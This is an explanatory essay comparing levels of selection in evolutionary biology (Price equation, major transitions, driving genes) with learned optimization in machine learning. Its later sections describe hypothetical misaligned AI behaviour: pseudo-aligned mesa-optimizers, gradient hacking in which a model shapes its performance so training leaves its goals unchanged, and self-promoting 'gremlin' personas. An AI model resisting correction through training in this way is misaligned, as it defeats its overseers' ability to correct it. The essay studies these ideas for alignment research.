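# When nested optimization produces a new agent: lessons from levels of selection

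## Background on levels of selection and learned optimizers

Natural selection makes traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce more common over generations. In a herd of deer, for example, the faster animals escape predators more often and leave more young, which tend to be fast too. The same process can act on the genes and cells inside a deer, and on groups of animals. Several times in the history of life, it has turned groups of independent organisms into a single new organism. Biologists and philosophers study these cases under the name "levels of selection".

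Machine learning has a related problem. Training a neural network is a form of optimization, a search for whatever scores best on some criterion. The trained network may itself be an optimizer with its own criterion. Evolution is the usual comparison, because it produced human brains, and humans pursue many things besides leaving descendants. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of both processes.

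### The conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. According to these principles, a population evolves while its individuals differ from one another, their differences affect their fitness (the expected number of offspring each leaves), and fitness is heritable, so that the offspring of more successful types tend to be more successful too.

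Lewontin pointed out that this requires no particular mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would serve as well as genes. It also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The "individuals" don't have to be organisms either. Living things come in nested ranks, with genes inside cells, cells inside bodies, and bodies sometimes inside colonies. At each step, the smaller units are parts and the larger unit they compose is the whole. A level of selection is any rank at which the entities vary, pass on their traits and differ in reproductive success.

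Molecules can evolve by natural selection in a test tube. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues added RNA to a solution of RNA building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants copied faster than the original and took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, but without the chemical both doubled every minute. Selection can also act on cells inside a body. Lewontin treated a tumour as natural selection among cells, in which a line that has lost the normal limits on division crowds out its neighbours. He described chemotherapy as a change of environment that puts dividing cells at a disadvantage. Populations can undergo selection too, since they "die" by going extinct and "reproduce" by budding off colonies that share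 their character.

Selection acts on the *t* gene in house mice at three levels at once. In a male with one copy, about 85% of the effective sperm carry *t*, rather than the usual half, so selection among the genes within a male favours it. Males with two copies are sterile, so selection among organisms works against it. Selection among groups also works against it, because one or two males dominate a typical small group, and some groups end up with only sterile males and die out, along with their copies of *t*.

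Selection at a level can be weak even when that level meets the conditions for it. Lewontin argued that the response to selection depends on how faithfully descendants inherit a unit's fitness and how quickly units are born and die. Populations pass on their fitness poorly because migrants keep changing their make-up, and they turn over slowly because most last for many generations of their members. He therefore expected selection among populations to be weaker than selection among organisms in nearly every case.

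### The levels-of-selection debate

Before the 1960s many biologists explained behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species without asking how that behaviour could survive competition among the members. V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the idea explicit in 1962 by proposing that animals restrain their own numbers so that the population does not exhaust its food. But an animal that does not hold back leaves more young than its neighbours, and its descendants take over. George Williams, whose 1966 book became the standard critique, argued that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist", a line that Wilson (2017) uses as an epigraph in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*. Williams wanted biologists to assume selection among alternative versions of a gene unless the evidence clearly ruled it out.

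W. D. Hamilton had meanwhile explained much altruism without appealing to groups. In his theory of kin selection, a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by the act, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, meaning how much more genetically alike they are than two individuals drawn at random from the population. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping them spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses. In 1976 Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators, which make copies of themselves, from vehicles, the bodies that house them. He argued that the units that matter are replicators, above all genes, and that biologists had been arguing about vehicles instead.

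Group selection came back in the 1970s in a more careful form, multilevel selection theory. Its proponents grant that selfish members tend to outreproduce altruists within any one group, and ask whether groups with more altruists can outreproduce other groups by enough to offset this. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, give a numerical example. Individuals live in pairs, and each would leave three offspring if neither helped the other. An altruist gives up one offspring to provide its partner with four more. In a mixed pair, the altruist leaves two offspring and its partner seven, so the altruist does worse. But a pair of altruists leaves twelve in total, while a selfish pair leaves six. Whether altruism spreads depends on how often altruists meet one another, which is close to what *r* measures in Hamilton's rule.

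Their example also shows that "group fitness" is ambiguous. It can mean the number of offspring the members leave, in which case the altruistic pairs are the fittest, or the number of new groups a group founds, in which case all the pairs tie because each founds exactly one in this model. Both usages are common, so a claim about the fitness of a whole is hard to assess until one knows whether it counts new parts or new wholes.

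Few biologists now deny that selection can act on groups. They disagree more about whether kin selection and multilevel selection are rival explanations or mathematically equivalent descriptions of the same process. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 modelling studies, 68 of which address this question. Twelve affirm the equivalence without reservation and three reject it. The other 53 either say that it depends on the case or accept the mathematics but deny that it settles which explanation is right. Teaching has changed less than research opinion. Greene, McPeek and colleagues (2025), who work on multilevel selection, found in *Multilevel Selection in the Margins* that nine widely used undergraduate textbooks generally dismiss it as unimportant compared with selection on individuals.

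Part of the dispute came from missing data. When the Australian authorities released the myxoma virus against rabbits, it killed more than 99% of those it infected, but within years the strains in the wild had become milder. Mosquitoes carry the virus and do not bite dead rabbits, so strains that killed more slowly had longer to spread. Lewontin attributed the change to selection among groups, with the viruses in each rabbit forming one group, while others attributed it to selection among individual viruses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) points out that both models predict a milder virus, and that nobody at the time had the fact needed to decide between them, which was whether an infected rabbit typically carried one strain or a mixture.

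The phrase "unit of selection" also caused confusion because, as the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd found, it covered four different questions: which entities selection acts on, which ones reproduce or make copies of themselves, which end up with adaptations, and which benefit in the long run. Being selected is especially easy to confuse with being adapted. Dark peppered moths became more common in industrial conditions because they suited their surroundings better, but no new design accumulated. The beaks of Darwin's finches did change cumulatively, beyond anything in the ancestral population. Similarly, selection can act on a group even if the group has no machinery that evolved for its benefit.

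### Major transitions

Lewontin took the nested ranks of life as given, but the earliest living things had no such ranks, so their origin needs an evolutionary explanation. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry sought one in a 1995 book on what they called the major transitions. They characterized a major transition both as a change in how information is stored and passed on and as an event after which entities that could once replicate independently can replicate only as part of a larger whole.

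The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, counts an event as a major transition only if units that once lived on their own evolve into the parts of a new, larger unit. This excludes the genetic code, the change from RNA to DNA, sex and human language, which were all on the original list. He finds the notion of a "way in which information is transmitted" murky, and thinks a general theory is more likely to succeed if the events it covers really resemble one another. Szathmáry has defended the broader usage, arguing that new larger units and new ways of transmitting information go together. A many-celled body, for instance, needs some way for a dividing liver cell to produce more liver cells. That is a reasonable point about causes, but it doesn't justify using one term for both kinds of change, and only Okasha's sense concerns parts and wholes.

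West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, restrict the term in much the same way. They consider a transition complete only when the parts can no longer replicate alone and so little conflict remains among them that one can treat the whole as a single organism. A group can meet one condition without the other. In social aphids, conflict is negligible, but the queens can still breed without the workers and soldiers. In *Melipona* bees, the members depend on one another, but conflict persists. By their account, humans meet neither condition.

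The biologist David Queller sorted the transitions by how their parts are related. In a fraternal transition, the parts are relatives, often clones, such as cells that stay attached after division. Kin selection can explain why some of them give up reproducing, since they are helping copies of their own genes. In an egalitarian transition, the parts are unlike and may belong to different species. Kinship cannot explain cooperation between such partners, so each has to gain directly, typically because the other supplies something it lacks. Relatives start out alike and divide the labour after they have formed a group, whereas partners from different species can already be specialised when they join. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, describe the two routes as "staying together" and "coming together".

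| Once-independent parts | New whole | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Genome | Egalitarian |
| An archaeon and a bacterium (two kinds of simple cell) | Eukaryotic cell, the complex cell of animals and plants | Egalitarian |
| Single cells | Many-celled organisms: animals, plants, fungi, some algae | Fraternal |
| Solitary insects | Colonies of honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites | Fraternal |
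| Organisms of two species | Inseparable partnerships, such as aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria | Egalitarian |

These transitions were not inevitable. Multicellular life arose at least sixteen times, as Okasha notes, but the great majority of bacterial lineages have never gone through a transition.

### Gradient descent and mesa-optimizers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Engineers choose a measure of error, the loss, and use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the parameters automatically so that the loss falls. The procedure runs the network on some examples and computes the loss. For each parameter, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction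 that lowers the loss, further where the slope is steeper, and repeats the process. In symbols, a parameter *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope and η is a small step size. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of adjustment to a system that acts in an environment, to increase a numerical reward. Plain gradient descent adjusts a single network, whereas natural selection sorts among many variants.

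Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied the vocabulary for what such a procedure might produce. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans, outputs or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Producing good results does not make a system an optimizer. For example, somebody optimized a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Image classifiers are also optimized, but they generally don't perform this kind of search either.

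A trained network might itself be an optimizer, predicting where each of several plans would lead and picking the one with the best outcome. The training procedure is then called the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses (the loss or the reward) is the base objective. The network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that Hubinger and colleagues translate as "below", and the criterion by which it picks plans is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever training found that produced good performance. Inner alignment is agreement between the two objectives, while outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.

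The two objectives can differ without any sign of it during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, in which case its objective agrees with the base objective here too, or it may go just as competently to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective matches the base objective on the training data but differs from it in some other settings.

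Hubinger and colleagues illustrate learned optimization with evolution, which to a first approximation selects organisms for genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out routines that selection has shaped. Human brains, however, search for ways to reach goals, and spreading one's genes is seldom among them, as when people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

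The general question is when something produced by optimization acquires aims that differ from those of the process that produced it. Applied to natural selection or gradient descent, "aims" is shorthand for a criterion, since neither process wants anything. Applied to the product, the word presupposes an agent, which for Okasha is roughly a thing whose traits serve one overall goal. The question covers two quite different situations. In one, a part multiplies at the expense of the whole, as a tumour does. In the other, the whole has the differing aim, as with the agent in the maze that heads for red things. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a subagent inside the network, because it is the network itself. Either situation can occur without the other, since a person whose cells all cooperate may still want no children, and a person with cancer may want many.

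## Three ways an optimization process can give rise to a new agent

### Brains, tumours and many-celled bodies

Evolution produced people who want no children, tumours, and multicellular bodies, each in a different way. The first two depart from what selection favoured. Arguments about AI often draw on all three examples at once, so it helps to distinguish them.

Sometimes the whole that selection acts on becomes an optimizer, as with animals whose brains search for ways to reach goals. This can happen without conflict among the body's parts.

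In other cases, a part of an existing whole starts to promote itself. Tumours do this, and so do driving genes such as *t* in mice, which get into more than the usual half of the sperm or eggs.

A group of parts can also become a new whole, as when single cells formed the first animals. Most accounts of such transitions start from parts that were once independent. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) raises the possibility, less discussed by biologists, that components that arise inside a single lineage could become part of what parents pass on to offspring. If so, a new whole may not always need independent founders.

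All three can happen in one lineage. Our ancestors became multicellular and later evolved brains that plan, and we still get cancer. Each case calls for different evidence. We have to know what a brain is aiming at to tell whether its aims differ from the criterion that shaped it. We can recognise a self-promoting part by counting its copies and measuring how much they harm the whole, without assuming that it aims at anything. A new whole exists once the group reproduces as a unit and its parts no longer reproduce on their own.

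In Hubinger and colleagues' argument, a mesa-optimizer is the whole network. They generally treat the base optimizer as a plain algorithm, rather than as an intelligent agent that decides to create another. Their example is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that rates its possible actions by searching a branching tree of predicted states. Its designers built that search in, but a sufficiently flexible network might learn something similar. The search would then be how the network as a whole works, with no competing part inside it. Evidence about whether a network's circuits compete with one another would therefore neither confirm nor refute the worry about mesa-optimizers.

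### Daemons and demons

Hubinger and colleagues chose their vocabulary partly to replace an older term, "optimization daemons", which they considered potentially misleading. The older term came out of discussions of humans and evolution, and they thought this gave it anthropomorphic connotations.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, shows another problem with the term. It defines a daemon as an optimizer that "crystallizes" out of a system under heavy optimization pressure. Its standard example is humans as daemons of natural selection, where a whole became an optimizer. In its AI example, an advanced AI heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems, and a daemon emerges and takes over, pursuing something that used to correlate with the amount of available computer memory. That looks more like a part acting against the whole that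 contains it. The definition covers both cases because "system" can mean either the part or the whole.

The article's safeguards are just as mixed. One is to search only among designs too simple to contain a daemon. Arbital suggests that a three-layer network with no feedback connections and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably be safe however hard one optimized it. This would guard against a whole that becomes an optimizer. Another safeguard is for an AI to create only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties, which is a rule about parts.

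In *Demons in Imperfect Search*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020) uses a similar word for something narrower. He pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a hill. The ball's position represents the current parameters, and its height represents the loss. The ball responds only to the slope underneath it, so a small bump can hide a steep drop just beyond. Now and then two nearby bumps push the ball in different directions, and it rolls on beside whichever pushed more effectively. If this happens often enough, the ball will tend to end up beside features that steer it well, such as high walls around a long, winding and nearly flat path.

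More generally, a search process is imperfect because it uses only local or random information, and some patterns persist by exploiting this imperfection. If these patterns compete and the better exploiters tend to win, a secondary selection process is under way inside the original one. This secondary process produces demons, and it can favour things that the original process does not.

His chemical example is the origin of life. A chemical system tends to move, through small random changes, towards states with lower free energy, which is roughly the energy available to do work. An energy barrier between a high state and a lower one can keep the system in the high state for a long time. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower such barriers in ways that led to more copies of themselves, and so evolution began. Evolution is the secondary process here, and enzymes and cells are its products.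 johnswentworth considers the two processes opposed, since living things hold on to free energy that the chemistry would otherwise dissipate.

His genetic example starts with selection among organisms, which tries out new combinations of genes partly at random. Some genes bias this process in their own favour. For example, he says a gene that makes its carriers have mostly sons might spread until the species dies out. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted this in a comment. Every child has one father and one mother, so when males are common the average daughter has more offspring than the average son, and selection should favour genes for having daughters. Ngo withdrew the objection after realising that the gene could be on the Y chromosome, which fathers pass only to sons. If a gene there makes all of a male's offspring sons, it reaches twice as many offspring as it otherwise would, however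 scarce females become. Whether such a gene keeps spreading therefore depends on how it is inherited.

These are self-promoting parts, although the chemical example went on to produce new wholes when molecules came together in cells. It is less clear how to recognise a demon. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, asked in the comments how a demon differs from a mere local optimum (a point better than everything near it but not the best overall), since a crater would trap the ball too. johnswentworth replied that the two kinds of terrain may not differ inherently, and that one has to look at the process. A search that stops in the first hole it meets contains no second search. Demons require holes or walls to compete, with the more effective ones winning. He thought this would happen where bumps that steer the ball tend to keep steering it, but not on a surface of unrelated random bumps.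 He could not say exactly what conditions it requires.

Kokotajlo applied the distinction to Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. One rule inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules, so the program used it more. Kokotajlo guessed that nothing would have displaced this rule, which would make it only a local optimum. Ngo argued for a stricter standard: a self-reinforcing loop is not an optimizer, so an account of demons should focus on demons' deliberate choices to reinforce themselves.

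That standard is too strict for the biology, since driving genes and the first self-copying molecules make no choices. Lewontin's three principles of variation, differences in success and heredity give a better test. In the hill example, the requirement that steering bumps lead to more steering bumps serves as heredity. The Eurisko rule had an advantage, but it left no varied descendants for selection to act on, so Kokotajlo's guess seems right. *Tessellating Hills* describes an attempt to observe demons forming under gradient descent on a fairly simple mathematical function, but whether ordinary training meets Lewontin's conditions is a separate question.

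### Two kinds of gradient hacking

The confusion between parts and wholes comes up again with gradient hacking, in which a model, or something inside it, influences how gradient descent changes it. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, distinguishes two kinds of gradient hacking but calls this distinction speculative.

In one case, the trained model is a mesa-optimizer whose goals imperfectly match its trainers' goals. It works out that training might change its goals, and it adjusts its performance so that the updates leave them unchanged. In the other, some circuits in the network resist being changed by training. Elmore says they "survive because they survive", and she expects this to be more common where the updates do not reach some part of the model, or where any change to that part raises the loss.

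The model that guards its goals is a whole network that has become an optimizer. It has to understand something about its own training and plan around it. The resistant circuits are parts of a network that preserve themselves, and they don't need to understand anything. A network could contain many such circuits, but it can be only one goal-guarding model. Neither case involves separate units joining into a new whole.

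Elmore's biological comparisons are less consistent. She likens the resistant circuits to driving genes, which fits because both are parts of a larger system. But she likens the goal-guarding model to selfish cell lineages such as cancers, which evade the immune system and don't die on schedule. Both escape control, but a cancer is a part multiplying at the body's expense, while the model is the whole network. The human mind, which Elmore also uses as an example of a mesa-optimizer, is a closer counterpart.

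*Demons, Simulators and Gremlins* applies the idea of self-promoting parts to language models. These models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and reinforcement learning can train them on their own attempts at a task. A "gremlin" would be a circuit, a set of circuits or a persona that makes the model more likely to choose tokens that increase the gremlin's influence over later tokens. More rounds of training and longer tasks would make it better at this, until it could overpower the model's other personas. The post calls this a "fairly loose and basically unfounded hypothesis".

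### What earns the word "agent"

So far "agent" has referred to networks and people, and saying that genes and circuits do things "for their own sake" comes close to calling them agents too. Biologists are used to speaking this way. They might say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true. The "goal" is the behaviour's evolutionary function, and the bee is an agent only in an as-if sense. Okasha thinks this way of speaking is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for an account of what goes on inside the bee.

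According to Okasha, biologists talk about goals as well as functions because a function belongs to a single trait, whereas a goal belongs to the whole organism. Treating an organism as an agent therefore assumes what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. He takes the idea from human agency, where it means that a person's goals fit together, or at least don't clearly conflict, and that the person's actions tend to further them. Small lapses don't undermine this unity, but with enough of them we can no longer say what the person is trying to do.

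Organisms sometimes fall short in the same ways. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a certain variant of the X chromosome make no sperm carrying a Y, and so have far fewer viable sperm than normal. Most of such a male's traits, including his mating behaviour, help him reproduce, but this one helps the variant X chromosome spread. An ant infected with a parasitic fluke climbs a blade of grass each evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to be eaten this way to complete its life cycle. The rest of the ant's behaviour serves the ant. A biologist who treated either animal as fully unified would misunderstand it.

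In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha finds it useful to treat the gene as the agent where the organism's unity breaks down. He also warns against treating natural selection itself as an agent. Robert A. Wilson discusses one of the book's examples in a review, also titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the energy-producing structures of the cell, prevent the plant from making pollen. Plants pass on mitochondria through their eggs, so making pollen doesn't help a mitochondrial gene spread. Okasha says that male sterility can be a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees, and that we could equally say the plant "tolerates" the sterility. If so, the example doesn't require us to treat the gene as the agent instead of the organism.

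He is right that there is no sharp threshold, and Okasha himself speaks of partial disunity. But treating the genes as agents is more informative than saying that the plant tolerates them. If we treat them as agents, we should expect genes for male sterility in mitochondria, which benefit from it, whereas the plant's tolerance gives us no reason to expect them there rather than elsewhere.

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) wants to apply this kind of standard. He complains that Okasha asks how well the concept of an agent describes living things, when the question should be whether it helps scientists make testable predictions. Physicists use point masses and perfectly straight lines, which don't exist either. Biologists often work out the best value of a trait and compare species against it, and "best" makes no sense without an agent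 and a goal. They can do this without believing that any trait has reached its optimum.

According to Gardner, evolutionary theory also determines which things can be agents. An individual organism qualifies, and its goal is to maximize its inclusive fitness, which includes its effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. A group qualifies only if selection within it is absent or negligible, as it is among clones. When a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, Gardner considers it valid to treat either the cell or the body as the agent, because their interests coincide and the predictions are the same. He also counts genes as agents, but by genes he means particular pieces of DNA rather than types of gene. He argues that if the agents were types, it would make no sense to say that the genes a child got from its mother have different interests from those it got from its father.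 A piece of DNA can even be altruistic, because it may help copies of itself elsewhere.

Some biologists and philosophers make a stronger claim, that all organisms really are agents and that neither physiology, development nor natural selection can explain their agency. *Biological agency* rejects this claim as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. The as-if version does not depend on the stronger claim, since it explains the appearance of agency by natural selection.

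### Looking at behaviour and looking inside

Hubinger and colleagues instead use internal search as their criterion. An outside observer cannot see the mesa-objective that guides the search and can only infer what they call the behavioural objective, the one the system's behaviour appears to optimize. Formally, this is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by observing behaviour and inferring which reward it would maximize.

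Almost anything has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective "1 if it does what a bottle cap does, 0 otherwise", but this tells us nothing about the bottle cap. A mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective is more informative because the mesa-objective determines it. After training, the network's outputs no longer depend on the base objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect its behaviour in new conditions to follow the mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective.

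Biologists have run into the same problem with behaviour. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day, and experiments with artificial light show that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant. Okasha notes that this behaviour probably evolved for an advantage that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. In a lake the two objectives would be hard to tell apart, much like doors and red things in the training mazes. Even knowing the right behavioural objective doesn't tell us how the behaviour comes about. *Portia* spiders hunt by taking long detours, during which they lose sight of their prey. Experiments found that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they seem to scan the ground and plan a route first.

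Experimenters can sometimes learn more about the mechanism behind a behaviour by changing what an animal values. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson counts a rat's lever-pressing as habit if the rat learned to press for food and keeps pressing after the food has lost its appeal, because a goal-directed action should depend on whether the animal still wants the outcome. Okasha concludes from the wider debate that goal-directedness is most likely to be a real property if it consists in an inner representation of the goal that helps cause the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues hold a similar view, but they also require a search through options, which is more demanding than representing a goal.

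They are not certain of their own criterion. They are ultimately worried about systems that push the world in a coherent but unsafe direction. They assume that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system without referring to search, as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. This definition doesn't require identifying an algorithm inside the system, but it seems to include a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl, an example that earlier theorists of goal-directedness worked hard to exclude.

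The criteria of Hubinger and colleagues, Okasha and Gardner give different answers for a bottle cap, a plant, a driving gene and a human.

| | Hubinger and colleagues: does it search internally? | Okasha: do its traits serve one goal? | Gardner: does treating it as an agent help prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Yes, but the goal is its designer's | No, the designer is the useful agent |
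| Plant | No | Mostly, with exceptions such as male sterility | Yes, as a maximizer of inclusive fitness |
| Driving gene | No | Yes, they spread copies of it | Yes, where its interests differ from the organism's |
| Human | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for evolved traits |

The bottle cap is a problem for the view that unity of purpose is enough for agency. Jonathan Birch, in another review titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, makes the same point with a watch. Its parts all serve one purpose, but nobody finds it useful to treat it as an agent. Birch suggests that we are inclined to treat organisms as agents because they are well adapted and also behave flexibly, so they face something like real choices. A gene doesn't make choices, so when we imagine it picking the version of itself that will spread furthest, we are describing one version becoming more common than another. Birch calls this way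 of thinking "more richly fictional" than treating organisms as agents.

The columns disagree about humans more than the table shows, because they refer to different goals. In the as-if sense, "goal" means evolutionary function, so a person's goal is fitness, and someone who decides against having children is failing to pursue it. By the criterion of Hubinger and colleagues, the same person may be very competently pursuing a goal of their own other than fitness. The as-if criterion therefore cannot reveal a mismatch between a mesa-objective and a base objective, because it attributes the base objective to the product from the start. The internal-search criterion can reveal that mismatch, but it misses conflicts that involve no search, such as a driving gene damaging its carriers for generations.

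## How selection among parts and selection among wholes can oppose each other

When selection favours a trait at one level and works against it at another, as with the *t* gene in mice, the outcome depends on the sizes of the two effects. Biologists usually compare them with an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s.

### The two-level Price equation

Suppose we can express a trait as a number, *z*. For altruism, let *z* be 1 for altruists and 0 for everyone else, so the average of *z* is the share of altruists in the population. Let *w* be the number of offspring an individual leaves, and assume that offspring have exactly their parent's value of *z*.

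A parent with many offspring counts for more in the next generation's average than a parent with few. The average trait among the offspring is therefore the average of *w* × *z* divided by the average fitness, *w̄*. Subtracting the parents' average, *z̄*, gives the change from one generation to the next, Δ*z̄*. If we then multiply through by *w̄*, we get

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = E(*wz*) − *w̄* *z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)

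where E stands for an average over the population. The middle expression is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

Now divide the population into groups of equal size. An individual's fitness can differ from the population's average because its whole group does better or worse than other groups, or because the individual does better or worse than the rest of its group. Its trait can differ in the same two ways. If we multiply these deviations together and average them, the mixed terms cancel, because deviations from a group's own average add up to zero. This leaves

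*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*) within each group]

where *W* and *Z* are a group's average fitness and average trait. In words, mean fitness times the change in the trait equals the covariance between groups plus the average covariance within groups. The first term is positive for altruism if groups with more altruists are more productive. The second is negative if altruists do worse than their selfish neighbours. If the groups differ in size, the larger ones need more weight.

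When offspring differ systematically from their parents, the equation must include another term for imperfect transmission. At the group level, selection within groups is a form of imperfect transmission, because a group with many altruists produces offspring with a slightly smaller share of altruists.

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so nobody can use it to predict anything without first supplying the fitnesses. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballers' joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020) replies in *Price's equation made clear* that this is exactly what a beginner needs to know, and he values the equation as a general definition of selection. The equation also leaves open which level of selection will prevail, whereas Wynne-Edwards had assumed that the group's interest would.

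### A worked example

In a simple example, one group of 100 has 80% altruists and another group of 100 has 20%. An individual's fitness is 1 + 0.5 × (the share of altruists in its group), minus 0.1 if it is an altruist, so altruists help everyone in their group but reduce their own fitness.

| | Group with 80% altruists | Group with 20% altruists | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
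| Offspring per selfish member | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.16 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 104 of 132 | 20 of 108 | 124 of 240 |
| Altruists' share afterwards | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Altruism becomes rarer in both groups but more common overall, because the group with more altruists contributes more of the next generation. Average fitness is 1.32 in that group and 1.08 in the other. The covariance between altruism and fitness is +0.036 between groups and −0.016 within each group. Their sum is +0.020, and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.2 gives the overall rise of 1.7 percentage points.

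If altruism costs 0.3 instead, the between-group term falls to +0.018, because the altruists' losses lower the average fitness of the group that has most of them. The within-group term becomes more negative, at −0.048. Altruism then falls from 50% to 47.3%. The two terms cancel at a cost of 0.18.

Selection among groups still favours altruism in the costlier case, but selection within groups is stronger, so selfishness becomes universal. Sober and Wilson point out in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011) that it would be absurd to call this outcome an adaptation for the good of the group.

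The result also depends on how much the groups differ. With the cost back at 0.1, suppose both groups start with 50% altruists. The between-group term is now zero, and altruism falls to 47.9%. If instead one group is all altruists and the other has none, the two types never compete within a group, and altruism rises to 58.3%. The population has the same total variation in both cases, but it lies within groups in the first and between them in the second. Relatedness matters because relatives resemble one another, so grouping them moves variation from within groups to between them.

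*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* applies the equation to cooperators that die when they help. When the population splits into very small groups, most groups contain only one type, and the covariance between fitness and the initial share of cooperators is large. As average group size increases, this covariance shrinks and the loss within groups grows. The two are equal at an average group size of about 1.5, which agrees with the experiments.

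The rise to 51.7% in the first example would not last if the two groups kept growing in isolation. The altruists' share falls in any group that also has selfish members, so altruists would eventually disappear from both groups. Altruism can persist only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups.

### Counting offspring parts or offspring wholes

The two meanings of group fitness correspond to two kinds of multilevel selection, which the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished. The examples above are multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), which counts offspring individuals. Individuals are the focus, groups are part of their circumstances, and the result is a change in how common different types of individual are. Multilevel selection 2 (MLS2) counts new groups, and the result is a change in how common different types of group are. The trait can then be one that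 no individual has, such as a group's sex ratio. In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod treats the origin of new individuals as a move from MLS1 to MLS2.

Counting daughter individuals and counting daughter groups can give different answers, as they did for Kramer and Meunier's altruistic and selfish pairs. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, proposes replacing both counts with reproductive value, an entity's expected genetic contribution to the distant future. A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' values, so adding up daughter individuals gives the same result as adding up daughter groups. Most tumours have no reproductive value because their cells die with the body, so by this standard their growth is not natural selection in the strict sense. The facial cancer that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting is an exception.

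This solves the accounting problem, and Gardner wants to drop the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2. But the distinction also marks whether the wholes reproduce at all. A crowd that never founds another crowd still has a reproductive value because its members have children, but crowds are not evolving as wholes. Gardner's method also has trouble when members differ in kind. A parasitic wasp may lay one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the siblings compete for food. Because selection on males and on females needs separate calculations, the pair may have no meaningful fitness as a group.

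### Groups that merely differ in composition

The main objection to Price's partition in MLS1 is that it can give a positive covariance between groups even when the groups have no effect on fitness. Suppose the same two groups are herds of deer, and the trait is running speed. Slow deer leave 1 offspring and fast deer leave 1.5, whatever herd they live in. The herd with 80% fast deer has an average fitness of 1.4, and the herd with 20% has an average of 1.1. The covariance between groups is +0.045, more than a third of the total of +0.125, even though the deer would evolve in the same way if there were no herds. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this point with an example about height, and Michod calls such herds pseudo-groups.

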